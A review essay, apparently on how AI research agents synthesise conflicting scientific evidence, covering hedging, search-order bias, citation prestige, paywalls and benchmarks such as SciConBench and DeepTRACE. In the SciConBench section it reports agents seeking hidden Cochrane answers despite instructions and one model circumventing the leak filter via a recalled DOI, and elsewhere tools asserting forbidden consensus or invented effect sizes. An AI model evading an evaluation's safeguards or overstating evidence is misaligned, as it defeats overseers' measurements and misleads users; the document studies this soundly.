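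The results in the table raise the same doubt on a larger scale. When the models chose a conclusion that at least one study supported, Gemini 3.6 Flash matched the reference 55% of the time and GPT-6.1 Terra 45%. If each question had only two possible answers, random guessing would do about as well. The models may be unable to tell which evidence is stronger, or the abstracts may often not settle it, in which case declining to choose was the better response. One way to find out would be to have experts pick a side independently, without seeing a proposed answer, and measure how often they agree. The agreement figures that Zhang and colleagues report are for approving proposed labels and answers, which is easier to agree on.

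Pushing the models to commit to one position made them only slightly more accurate. When they were given the evidence state and the rule, the share of answers that took one position on substantive conflicts rose from 10% to 20%, but the share that matched the reference rose only from 12.9% to 13.8%. The share of answers with claims that the abstracts fully supported fell from 75% to 71%, and the share that were consistent from beginning to end fell from 67% to 61%. Some models invented reasons for their choice, or took a side and then retracted it in the limitations.

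The prompt might have discouraged the models from weighing studies, because it prohibited "quality rankings". Zhang and colleagues tested this on 100 substantive conflicts with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that hedged most. When they clarified that the model could compare study designs described in the abstracts, its matches rose from 6 to 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The wording does not seem to be the main problem, at least for that model.

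An earlier benchmark, *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), has nearly the opposite rule. The team collected 458 questions, ran each through Google Search, and had experts label how the results related to each other. If the results conflicted because some were out of date, a model should give the latest answer. If they contained conflicting opinions or research findings, it should summarise the sides neutrally. An answer that only lays out both sides would pass this test but fail the one by Zhang and colleagues.

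Conflicting opinions and findings were by far the hardest category. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning on, handled only 36.2% of these questions as expected. Its failed answers gave only one viewpoint or strongly favoured one of several. Across the whole benchmark, the search results supported 96% of the model's factual sentences, so a check of citation support alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

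The score rose to 73.3% when the model first had to name the type of conflict and then answer with that label available, and to 87.9% when it received the correct label. So the model could write a balanced answer, but often failed to identify questions that called for one. On questions without any conflict, however, naming the type first lowered the score slightly, from 78.4% to 74.7%. The model already tended to hedge on questions with a clear answer, and the extra prompt to think about conflict may have increased this tendency.

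These results show that models sometimes fail to report disagreement between the sources they are given, which the hedging results alone might lead one to doubt. However, the results come from an older model and ordinary web pages, and the category mixes very different questions. A neutral summary suits "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" but not another of the examples, whether paracetamol works better than placebo, because trials on that question differ in quality and should be weighed accordingly.

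Neither rule works for every disputed question, and a single pass-or-fail score doesn't show which part of the task a model got wrong. Separate scores for reporting the conflict and for identifying the stronger evidence with suitable confidence would be more informative. Declining to choose a side should count as an error only when most experts, working independently, favour the same one.

BioConflict, a 2026 benchmark by Kirubakaran and Gagnier, partly addresses this question. Zhang and colleagues describe it as using 250 pairs of papers to test whether models can detect a contradiction, extract the study conditions that might explain it, and write a synthesis. It cannot test whether a model would favour the finding of four weak studies over that of one strong study, because it presents only two papers at a time.

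## Does the search favour one side before writing begins?

A research agent has to find its studies before it can read them, and what it finds early affects what it looks for later.

Suppose an agent is researching the back-pain treatment and opens a favourable trial that attributes the benefit to reduced inflammation. Its next query may include "reduces inflammation", which matches other favourable trials better than those that found no benefit. It may then open the results that fit its notes. After three trials that agree, it may decide it has enough and stop before reaching either of the two that found harm. Each decision is reasonable, and the agent may correctly report everything it read.

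*Search Shapes Conclusions* treats the documents an agent reads as a sample from a candidate pool, the fixed set of documents available for a question. Each document gets a score $Y$ for its evidence direction, from −1 (fully against) to +1 (fully in favour). The audit then compares two averages:

$$\theta^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i, \qquad \hat\theta_{\text{read}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Y_{J_t}$$

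The first is the average over all $N$ documents in the candidate pool. The second is the average over only the documents the agent read, where $J_t$ is the document it chose in round $t$ of $T$. In the ten-study example, five studies score +1, three score 0 and two score −1, so the pool average is 0.3. If the agent reads three favourable studies and one study that found no effect, the average of what it read is 0.75.

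Four studies drawn at random would average 0.75 or more one time in six, so researchers have to run many searches and change one thing at a time.

### How far the order of results can move the evidence

*Search Shapes Conclusions* changed only the order of the documents in each pool, putting either the supporting or the opposing ones first.

For medical questions, they used MS2, a dataset that Jay DeYoung and colleagues released in 2021 for testing programs that summarise several medical studies together. Each question concerns one treatment and one outcome. For each study, the data give the probability that the outcome rose significantly, fell significantly or did neither, and the score is the first probability minus the second. A study with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 scores 0.6. A positive score means only that a significant rise was more likely than a significant fall. A rise is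 good if the outcome is survival and bad if it is pain.

The main test used 200 MS2 questions with 3,169 studies, about 16 per question. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, wrote the queries, and each search made four selections. Switching between the two orders moved the average over the documents read by 0.24. In another analysis, of a separate 200 MS2 questions, the shift was only about 0.04. The paper does not reconcile the two figures, so the effect of order on medical questions is uncertain.

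The shift was larger with Open Deep Research, a public agent that the team ran on Qwen2.5-32B. It researched 36 claims from PERSPECTRUM, a dataset of debate claims with documents for and against each one. The team ran each claim three times in each of two orders, for a total of 216 runs. After two documents, reordering had moved the average by 0.58 on the scale from −1 to 1. Swapping one of the two documents for one from the opposite side moves the average by 1, so a shift of 0.58 is equivalent to such a swap in somewhat more than half of the paired runs.

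The two runs in each pair started from the same state with the same first query. By the fourth search, the two runs were using different queries in 64% of pairs and had read different sequences of documents in 75%. The order of the results had changed what the runs found early, which then changed the rest of the search.

These orderings were artificial, since ordinary search engines don't sort documents by the side they favour. The team's search tool also picked documents at random, with odds shifted by the imposed order, and the team chose how large that shift was. The 0.58 shows that an agent can be steered this way, but it doesn't measure how far a normal search would steer it.

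The agent's average was also 0.57 away from the pool average. Much of this error could come from reading so few documents rather than from bias, since two documents drawn at random from an evenly divided pool would miss by 0.5 on average.

In another experiment on 36 PERSPECTRUM claims, searching for up to ten rounds helped only partly. The error fell from 0.84 after one round to 0.41 after ten, but reordering still moved the final average by 0.96. The program that chose the documents considered which side each one visibly favoured, which may have made the order matter more.

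### Do newer models have the same problem?

Xiao and Yu (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They created small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so the models could not answer from memory. Each question had one right answer, and some documents supported a wrong one.

In one experiment, the first page of search results always contained the same three documents: one supporting each of two answers, and one neutral. The agent could search or open a document three times in total. Agents adopted the wrong answer more often when the document supporting it was listed first. The increase was 26 percentage points for Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it ranged from 8 to 66 across the nine models with a clear effect.

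When the models received all the evidence in full, its order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten. Searching therefore seems to make models more sensitive to the order of evidence, which the reading tests in the previous section would not detect. The comparison is not exact, because a model that receives everything also doesn't have to work within a search limit.

The models went wrong at different stages. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs. It never adopted the wrong answer in those 58, but did so in 43% of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 runs and still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of them. Better search might help Opus 5 but would do little for GPT-5.6 Sol.

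A user's guess can also bias a search. Xiao and Yu added a sentence to the question saying that the user believed a wrong answer but was not sure. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, and the share of its runs in which the search returned any counter-evidence fell by 41 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster model in the same family, showed a similar pattern. Its queries tended to repeat the name the user had suggested, and a keyword search favours documents containing that name, so the wording alone may explain much of the effect. Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

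An agent's own earlier steps can also keep it on the wrong path. After ten steps down a dead end, Qwen3-Next changed its strategy in 23.5% of runs, compared with 87% after an equally long but neutral history. Seven other models changed strategy 4 to 17 percentage points less often after the dead end than after the neutral history, and one showed no effect.

These experiments show that documents found early can still redirect current models. But the experiments used documents of about 18 words and questions with one true answer and a planted wrong one. A disputed literature has no planted wrong answer, and we cannot use these rates to estimate how often reviews are one-sided.

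### Estimating what the agent missed

*Search Shapes Conclusions* also proposes a way to estimate the pool average from a skewed search, called Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS). Before the search, a statistical model predicts the score of every document in the pool, including those the agent will never open. As the agent reads, CESS compares each document's actual score with the prediction. It gives more weight to errors on documents that the search was unlikely to pick, because each of these has to stand in for others that the agent missed. The uncapped estimate is

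$$\hat\theta_{\text{raw}} = \bar m + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_{J_t} - m_{J_t}}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

where $m_{J_t}$ is the predicted score of the document read in round $t$, $\bar m$ is the average prediction for the whole pool, and $K$ is the maximum number of rounds. The search had a probability $p_t$ of picking that document and a probability $s_t$ of continuing as far as round $t$. CESS then keeps only a fraction $\lambda$ of the correction:

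$$\hat\theta_{\text{CESS}} = \bar m + \lambda\,(\hat\theta_{\text{raw}} - \bar m)$$

and caps the result at −1 and 1.

Suppose that each time the back-pain agent opens a study, it has a 16% chance of picking each favourable study and a 4% chance of picking each of the others. Over many searches, the studies it reads will have an average score of 0.72. Suppose also that every predicted score is 0 and every search makes four selections. A favourable study then adds 1/1.6 = 0.625 to the sum, and a harmful one adds −1/0.4 = −2.5. If the agent reads three favourable studies and one that found no effect, dividing the sum by four gives a raw estimate of 0.47, whereas the plain average of the four scores is 0.75.

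If the fourth study had found harm, the raw estimate would have been −0.16. Such estimates average to the correct 0.3 over many searches, but a single search can be far off, so CESS keeps only part of the correction. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the two estimates become 0.23 and −0.08.

On the MS2 questions, CESS reduced the average error by 9.2%, from 0.174 to 0.158, and the effect of reordering by 39.4%. With the public agent, it reduced the error by 60.1%, to 0.23, and the effect of reordering by 87.2%, to 0.07. But in that test, the predictions made before the agent had read anything had an error of 0.24 on their own, so nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from them.

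CESS also did worse on one measure in the ten-round experiment. It put the evidence in the wrong category (positive, negative or neutral) 52% of the time, compared with 42% for the plain average of the documents read.

CESS would be difficult to use outside a laboratory. It needs a complete list of the relevant documents and the exact probability that the search would pick each one, and an agent searching the open web has neither.

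The pool average may also be misleading, because the team gave every study equal weight, although the method allows other weights. In the earlier example of five trials of a cold drug, the large trial would score +1 and the four imprecise ones 0, for a pool average of 0.2. That looks like weak support, even though the large trial is good evidence that the drug works.

### Why a corrected estimate does not measure the search's effect

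Suppose one agent's search returns the favourable back-pain studies first, so it reads documents averaging 0.72, while another's returns the unfavourable ones first, so it reads documents averaging −0.2. A perfect correction would turn both averages into 0.3, leaving no difference between them even though the agents had read very different evidence. *Search Shapes Conclusions* proves that, in general, a method that recovers the same pool average whatever the search does cannot also show what the search did.

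Measuring that effect requires running the search in different ways and comparing what the agent reads. The team did this in 4,800 runs on MS2 questions, varying whether the agent or a random draw chose the documents, and whether the search ran for ten rounds or until the agent decided to stop.

For a given question, the effect of the agent's choice of documents was fairly consistent over three repeats, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.68, where 1 means perfect repeatability. The correlation for the effect of its decision to stop was only about 0.10. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence of a consistent tilt from document choice than from stopping. As the proof predicts, differences between CESS estimates were a poor guide to the effect of document choice, with rank correlations of 0.24 and 0.27.

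### Which papers do models recommend from memory?

Models also favour certain papers before they search. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest as many references for each paper as it had.

The papers' own lists contained 274,951 references. GPT-4o produced 274,497 from memory, and 116,939 of them (43%) matched real publications. About 90% of the matched references were among the most cited 10% of papers in their field and year. More than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share in the papers' own lists.

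The titles of famous papers are easier to recall correctly, so counting only the real references could exaggerate the preference for highly cited papers. Algaba and colleagues tested a related explanation by comparing GPT-4o's real references with an equal number of the most cited ones from each human list. GPT-4o's references were still more cited. GPT-4o also suggested 29% of its real references for more than one paper.

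*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found a similar preference in ten other models. The real papers they recalled had median citation counts of 359 to 1,133, depending on the model, while the typical paper in the fields tested had 50 to 100. This comparison is less fair because the prompts asked for "influential" or "seminal" work, and human authors also cite papers better known than the average for their field.

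Retrieval may not remove the preference for famous papers, because search engines can favour them too. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) simulated communities of AI authors who cited one another. Hiding citation counts from these authors made citations less concentrated, but offering them random relevant papers instead of the most cited ones reduced concentration more.

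The models may still react to other signs of prestige. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer-science papers, then swapped details such as venues, authors and citation counts between prominent and obscure papers. The titles and abstracts stayed the same, but 39.2% of the recommendations changed. For GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the figure was between 22% and 27%. In a pilot with three small models, venue had the most influence and citation count had much less.

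A model can change its recommendation for reasons other than prestige. The models ran at default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt. Only 41% of the changes after a swap went to a paper with higher apparent prestige. When Jinadu and colleagues inflated the prestige of middling papers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked them slightly less often than chance. The evidence that prestige attracts models is therefore much stronger for the small models than for these two.

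### When does a preference for famous papers hide dissent?

A preference for highly cited papers tilts the evidence only if citation counts differ between the two sides. Suppose the five favourable back-pain studies appeared first and became the most cited, and the other five came later. An agent that reads the four most cited studies will read only favourable ones, and their average will be 1. If the four most cited are instead two favourable studies, one that found no effect and one that found harm, the average is 0.25, close to the pool's 0.3.

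The first pattern is likely when a striking early result attracts attention and later studies fail to repeat it. New criticism has also had less time to collect citations. In *Citing Less Critically*, the papers that people cited for contrast were on average newer and less cited than those they cited in support. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes an earlier finding by Tian and colleagues that models tend to recommend papers that build on existing research over papers that disrupt it, which would also put dissenters at a disadvantage.

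In other cases the preference for highly cited papers is harmless or even useful. Both sides of a long-running dispute may have famous papers, and a well-known refutation may have more citations than most of the studies it refutes. A large trial that settled a question may be the most cited paper on it, and reading that trial first would help an agent avoid giving weak studies the same weight.

Algaba and colleagues measured how well known the recommended papers were, but not which side they supported, so their results are only a reason to suspect that models cite dissenting papers too rarely.

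### Papers the agent cannot open

Some papers have almost no chance of entering the sample because the agent cannot access them. Al Kalbani and colleagues measured this using the 102 articles known to mention the "Spanish plume". They ran two agents with the same prompt, once without a subscription and once logged in through a university library.

| Agent | Found without login | Found with login |
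|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 42 of 102 | 82 of 102 |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 15 of 102 | 79 of 102 |

Besides paywalls, the agents ran into websites that block automated requests. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website refused Claude Code's requests, and the agent found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. Logging in got the agents past some of these blocks as well as paywalls, so the test cannot separate the effects of the two. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested one topic and ran each search once. Their task was also unusually hard, because many of the articles mention the phrase only in the body of the text, which some databases do not search.

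The five tools that searched for the articles, under differing login conditions, together found 78% of those published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. An agent that misses older articles could overlook an old dispute and report only the view that prevailed later.

How much of the literature an open-access search misses depends on the field. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), which describes a research system limited to open-access papers, cites open-access shares ranging from over 80% in astronomy to under 10% in pharmacy. These figures come largely from 2018, and the shares have probably risen since. The models in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* favoured open-access papers even when recalling references from memory. Between 77% and 92% of their real references were open access, compared with roughly half of the literature.

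Like fame, access biases the evidence only if it differs between the two sides. Suppose that the two back-pain studies that found harm and one that found no effect are behind paywalls, and the other seven have an average score of 0.71. In such cases, *Search Shapes Conclusions* recommends reporting a range instead of a corrected figure. Each missing study could score anywhere from −1 to 1, so the average for all ten could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and no statistical correction can narrow that range without further assumptions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) concludes that publishers should open the literature to machines as well as people, because papers its agents could not reach contributed nothing to their work.

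### What an abstract leaves out

An agent that cannot open a paper can often still read its abstract. *Less is More* (2026) summarises earlier research on biomedical abstracts, which found that some report harms incompletely, give numbers that differ from those in the article, or draw conclusions stronger than the evidence supports. If an abstract leaves out the harms, an agent that reads only the abstract can record a trial that found both benefit and harm as purely favourable.

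In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, rate how strongly different sections of about 14,000 articles stated the main result. The articles came from eight journals of one publisher. In six of the journals, including those on healthcare, chemistry and farming, the claims were weakest in the discussion section, where authors usually explain the limits of their work. In the humanities and social science journals, the sections differed little. Thelwall gave the model the whole article each time, so the study did not directly test what a model concludes from an abstract alone.

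Polzak and colleagues used the MedEvidence questions to compare how models performed with abstracts alone and with full articles where available. The best models usually did better with full articles, and DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose by 4.8%. Most of the weakest models did better with abstracts. One medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, gained 24.8% when given only abstracts, probably because it could not handle texts as long as the full articles. Access to a paywalled paper therefore helps only if the model can find and use details missing from the abstract.

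## How well do complete research tools answer open questions?

Experiments with fixed documents or rearranged search results isolate one step of a research tool's work. A few tests let the tool choose its queries, open some of the results and write up what it read, then evaluate the finished answer. These tests come closest to what users experience, since users see only that answer, but they often can't show which step caused an error.

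### A test built from Cochrane reviews

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduced SciConBench, a benchmark that had grown to 9,214 questions by October 2026. A language model wrote each question from the stated objectives of a Cochrane review, and the review's written conclusions serve as the reference answer. The main experiment used 268 reviews published after the tested models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

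An agent can search Google and a database of papers, and it can open web pages. It must finish with a one-paragraph conclusion. A filter on its tools removes Cochrane's pages, search results whose titles contain "Cochrane" or the title of a Cochrane review, and anything published after the review in question. It also blocks pages whose text mentions Cochrane or the review's title.

Language models then split the agent's conclusion and the reviewers' conclusion into atomic facts, which are statements that each contain one piece of information. An LLM judge labels each of the agent's facts as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or not supported. If the agent's conclusion has $n$ facts, of which the review supports $S$ and contradicts $C$, then

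$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{n}\left(1 - \frac{C}{n}\right)$$

Recall is the share of the reviewers' facts that the agent's conclusion also contains. Both measures compare an answer with a review, unlike citation precision and recall, which compare sentences with the sources they cite.

Suppose an agent writes 20 facts, of which the review supports 8 and contradicts 1. Precision is 8/20 × (1 − 1/20) = 0.38. If the answer also covers 3 of the reviewers' 10 facts, recall is 0.30 and F1 is about 0.34.

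The formula barely penalizes contradictions. If the contradicted fact had been unsupported instead, precision would have been 0.40 and F1 would still have rounded to 0.34. An answer that reversed the main finding could lose as little as one that misreported a detail.

The table shows the average F1 of some of the systems in three conditions. Google's AI Overview, Google's AI Mode and OpenEvidence (a search assistant for clinicians) are finished products, so the team could not put the filter between them and the web.

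| System | From memory | Search, reviews available | Search, reviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research (OpenAI) | | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
| o4-mini-deep-research (OpenAI) | | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
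| OpenEvidence | | 0.522 | |
| Google AI Overview | | 0.384 | |
| Google AI Mode | | 0.361 | |

With the reviews hidden, searching barely helped. Five models also answered from memory and did about as well as they did with search. The only difference large enough for the test to detect reliably was for Gemini 3 Pro, which did worse with search. A review published in 2025 mostly covers older studies, so the models had probably been trained on many of those studies, and perhaps on earlier versions of the review. The developers of DeepSeek and GLM do not publish when their training data ends, so those models may even have been trained on some of the reviews themselves.

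Newer models have improved, though unevenly. In a September 2026 round with the reviews hidden, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, while the six other models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. That round used 185 reviews published from July 2025 onwards, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. To address this, the live SciConBench dashboard runs the latest model from each of seven laboratories on a fixed core set of questions as well as on new reviews each month.

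Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall in the September round (0.481) and the lowest precision (0.264). It covered slightly more of the reviewers' points than GPT-6.1 Sol did, but it also made many more statements that the reviews do not support. How serious this is depends on what those statements were.

### Is it fair to hide the reviews?

A sensible person with one of these questions would look for a Cochrane review before reading any trials. A tool that finds the review and reports it accurately serves that person well, and a test that doesn't let tools use the review measures something the person may not care about.

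The case for hiding the reviews is that many questions have no recent review. If the reviews were available, a tool could score well just by copying them, and its score would not show how well it handles a question that nobody has reviewed. Jung and colleagues observed agents looking for the Cochrane conclusion even when told not to. For most of the systems that used Google search, the filter acted on between half and four fifths of those searches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro once got past the filter by recalling a review's DOI and requesting the article from a biomedical archive, a gap the team has since closed.

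The filter might also remove legitimate evidence, since a trial report can mention Cochrane without giving away the answer. This seems to have been a small problem, because when the team checked 150 tool outputs by hand, about 93% of those the filter had blocked did contain leaked material. Some of the drop in scores could still come from losing legitimate evidence rather than leaked answers, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

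The score with reviews available is a better guide to what a patient or doctor will get on a well-studied topic, and the score with reviews hidden is a better guide to a new topic. Neither score has a human baseline. Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' conclusions as answers, and these scored 0.95, which shows that the scoring procedure loses little. A second team of experts writing a conclusion from the same studies might score much lower, because they would choose different details to mention. They would also have far more time than the agents did.

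### Why "not supported" does not mean false

When the reviews were hidden from o3-deep-research, they supported 45.0% of the facts it wrote, contradicted 6.3%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 48.7%. That last group can include fabricated claims, but also true statements about side effects that the reviewers did not study or trials that they excluded. The judge checks facts against parts of the review, such as its abstract and plain-language summary, so it may also reject facts that appear only in the main text. Precision on this benchmark therefore measures overlap with the review more than it measures truth.

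Contradictions are better evidence of error. With the reviews hidden, 73% of o3-deep-research's conclusions contained at least one. Its conclusions averaged about 30 facts each, so even a low rate of contradiction per fact is enough to put at least one in most conclusions.

Whether an agent's answer contradicts a review may be debatable. In a question about surgery for bleeding in the brain, the agent wrote that large trials and meta-analyses had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery from early open surgery, while the reviewers had concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve both. Jung and colleagues class this as getting the direction of the effect wrong. But both statements could be accurate, because the review covers any surgery aimed at removing the clot and "may" signals low certainty. The agent's answer would still mislead a reader who wanted the overall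 conclusion.

In another example, which is harder to defend, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" showed that the DASH diet, an eating plan designed to lower blood pressure, reduces both cardiovascular disease and its risk factors. The reviewers had found the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, with evidence of low or very low certainty. Good evidence about a risk factor is only indirect evidence about the disease, but the answer merged the two. Agents also made the opposite mistake, describing evidence of high or moderate certainty as weak.

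The team read 20 agent logs to find out where answers went wrong. In 18, the agent made mistakes when combining the evidence, such as turning "very uncertain" findings into claims that a treatment works. Agents sometimes did this after retrieving the review itself. Some also reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. Only 6 logs showed errors in searching or choosing sources. Twenty logs are too few for a firm estimate, and distorted findings are easier to spot in a log than studies the agent never saw. Still, the logs are evidence that better search alone would not fix these tools.

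In SciConBench, agents often miss the experts' conclusion, and the logs show that overstated certainty is one reason. SciConBench does not report separate scores for questions on which the studies disagree, or how often agents manufacture a consensus.

### Google's AI answers and OpenEvidence

Jung and colleagues asked the three consumer and clinical products the same 268 questions. They also told the products to use the best evidence and discuss its limitations, uncertainty and contradictions, an instruction most users would not think to add.

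OpenEvidence did best, with an F1 of 0.522, about the same as o3-deep-research with the reviews available. It covered roughly half of the reviewers' facts. The reviews contradicted 3.0% of the facts it wrote, compared with about 6% for Google's two products, AI Overview and AI Mode. At least one contradiction appeared in 51% of OpenEvidence's conclusions, 56% of AI Overview's and 59% of AI Mode's.

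Jung and colleagues infer that these failures come from poor synthesis rather than missing information, because the tools had access to the reviews. The audit doesn't support that conclusion, because although the reviews were on the open web, it doesn't establish that a tool had retrieved the right one before writing a given answer. If an AI Overview never opened the review, it failed at searching rather than at synthesis.

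### One-sided answers to leading questions

DeepTRACE, the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, measures balance more directly, though not on scientific literature. Its 168 debate questions come from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public controversies. Many are worded to favour one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

An answer avoids the one-sided label if it has at least one statement on each side. A one-sided answer also counts as overconfident if an LLM judge rates the confidence of its tone 5 out of 5.

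The audit also uses two citation measures. Citation accuracy, which is the same as citation precision, is the share of an answer's citations that are correct. Citation thoroughness considers every pair of a statement and a listed source that supports it, and is the share of those pairs that the answer cites. For example, if a report has ten such pairs and makes seven citations, four of them correct, its accuracy is 4/7 and its thoroughness is 4/10.

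| Tool, August 2025 | One-sided | Overconfident | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
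| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 62.1% | 13.2% |

GPT-5 gave fewer one-sided answers in deep research mode than with ordinary web search, but more than half of its deep research answers were still one-sided. These reports averaged about 142 statements, so they were long enough to include an opposing one.

Copilot had the highest rate of one-sidedness but showed no overconfidence. The definition of one-sidedness may partly explain this, because it includes answers made up entirely of neutral statements. Short answers also have fewer chances to mention both sides, and only 13% of Copilot's statements were relevant to the question.

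The overconfidence column is the more relevant one for manufactured consensus, because an answer counts as overconfident only if it omits one side and sounds certain. The rate was below 20% for every tool in the table. Perplexity's ordinary search mode did much worse. More than 83% of its answers were one-sided and more than 90% were very confident, so at least 73% must have been both.

The citation figures are less trustworthy. For Perplexity's deep research mode, the audit found that 97.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source, yet 58% of its citations were accurate. These figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the accurate citations were attached to irrelevant statements. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the paper's table but 40.3% in its text. The method section also describes human checks of the judge's confidence scores and support labels, but not of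 the for-and-against labels that determine one-sidedness.

Someone who asks a leading question, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, is requesting reasons for one side, and a tool that supplies them has answered the question as asked. Xiao and Yu's experiments suggest that newer models differ in how much a user's stated guess sways them. All the products in the table have changed since August 2025, so the rates show that the failure was widespread then but don't show how common it is now.

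### Claims of consensus that the prompt had forbidden

Al Kalbani and colleagues studied a single scientific literature in much greater depth. They divided the work into four stages: finding the articles, interpreting each one, synthesising them and proposing future research. They tested six tools, but only three wrote syntheses: Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user uploads. Each of the three received all 102 articles on the Spanish plume, so missing papers could not explain the problems in their syntheses.

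The prompt required the tools to cite a source and page number for every claim and to give analytical studies more weight than passing mentions. It prohibited them from presenting repeated but unsupported claims as established facts, and from describing anything as a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one.

NotebookLM nevertheless wrote that there was "absolute consensus" on one point and called the plume "the primary driver" of Europe's most severe summer storms. Two experts rated the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one. One challenged both phrases. The other, who had led the published review of the same articles, noticed that all three tools used unusually strong language when describing areas of agreement.

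That passage responded to a prompt that listed ten themes, including one on areas of agreement and another on disagreements and uncertainty. Requiring a section on agreement may encourage a tool to report some. The team also ran each tool only once and did not test the prompt without its ban on unsupported claims of consensus, so the ban may have reduced such claims. The test does show that an explicit ban is not enough to prevent them.

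A synthesis can also go wrong by repeating its sources' mistakes. The 1968 article that first described the plume defined it as warm, dry air lying above a moist layer. Several later articles call it warm and moist, and so did one of the syntheses. That sentence would pass a check of citation support because articles in the collection support it. The expert reviewers recognised the error because they knew the original definition.

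The two experts scored each synthesis from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and both gave every tool a higher average for accuracy than for insight. The expert who had not worked on the published review gave the tools 3.6 to 3.8 for accuracy but only 2.3 to 2.5 for insight, and called the output "just a summary without any insights". The prompt may partly explain the low insight scores, since it penalised unsupported statements and never asked for interpretation.

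The two experts disagreed on which tool was best. The lead author of the published review rated Claude's synthesis far above the others, while the second expert rated all three about the same. They gave identical scores only 24% of the time. With one topic and two raters, the ranking of the tools is weak evidence, but the complaints both experts made independently are stronger evidence.

Citing more articles did not guarantee good selection. Claude cited 79 of the 102 articles, including all 18 that discuss the plume in depth, while Codex cited 27, including 13 of the 18. For future research, Codex and Claude proposed work close to what the published review recommends, whereas NotebookLM repeated gaps already identified in the articles.

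### What a consensus score counts

Some tools reduce a literature's findings to a chart. The best-known is the Consensus Meter, a feature of the commercial academic search engine Consensus. When a user asks a yes-or-no question, the tool labels each paper it uses as "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no" and shows the share of papers with each label. The meter needs at least five papers, according to Oregon State University Libraries.

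The percentages describe the papers at the top of the search results, not the whole literature. The tool summarises at most 10 papers in its quick mode, 20 in its standard paid mode and 50 in its deepest. The librarian Aaron Tay explains in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* (Tay, 2025) that it ranks papers by citation counts, recency and journal reputation as well as relevance. The chart can therefore favour whichever side of a dispute has the better-known papers. For most paywalled papers, the tool has only the title and abstract.

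The meter uses vote counting, which ignores the size of each study. It would probably show 80% "no" for the five invented trials of a cold drug, even though the drug works.

Tay's *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries* (2025) gives a real example. On whether chess training improves children's academic performance, the Consensus meter sorted 17 papers into 7 "yes", 2 "possibly", 4 "mixed" and 4 "no". None of the seven "yes" papers was a randomised trial, systematic review or meta-analysis, and the studies of those kinds were among the more negative ones. Tay concludes that the weight of the evidence points to no causal effect, so the percentages alone would make the question look more open than it is. The tool does display the number of such studies under each label, which is how Tay spotted the pattern.

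The meter can also make weak evidence look like agreement. *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, an informal test from September 2025 by McGill University's Office for Science and Society, asked whether ivermectin can treat cancer. In its written summary, the tool reported that there was not enough evidence in humans, but the meter above it leaned heavily towards "yes". The meter misled in the same way on whether skin can quickly absorb a dangerous amount of fentanyl, although the tool's text answered correctly.

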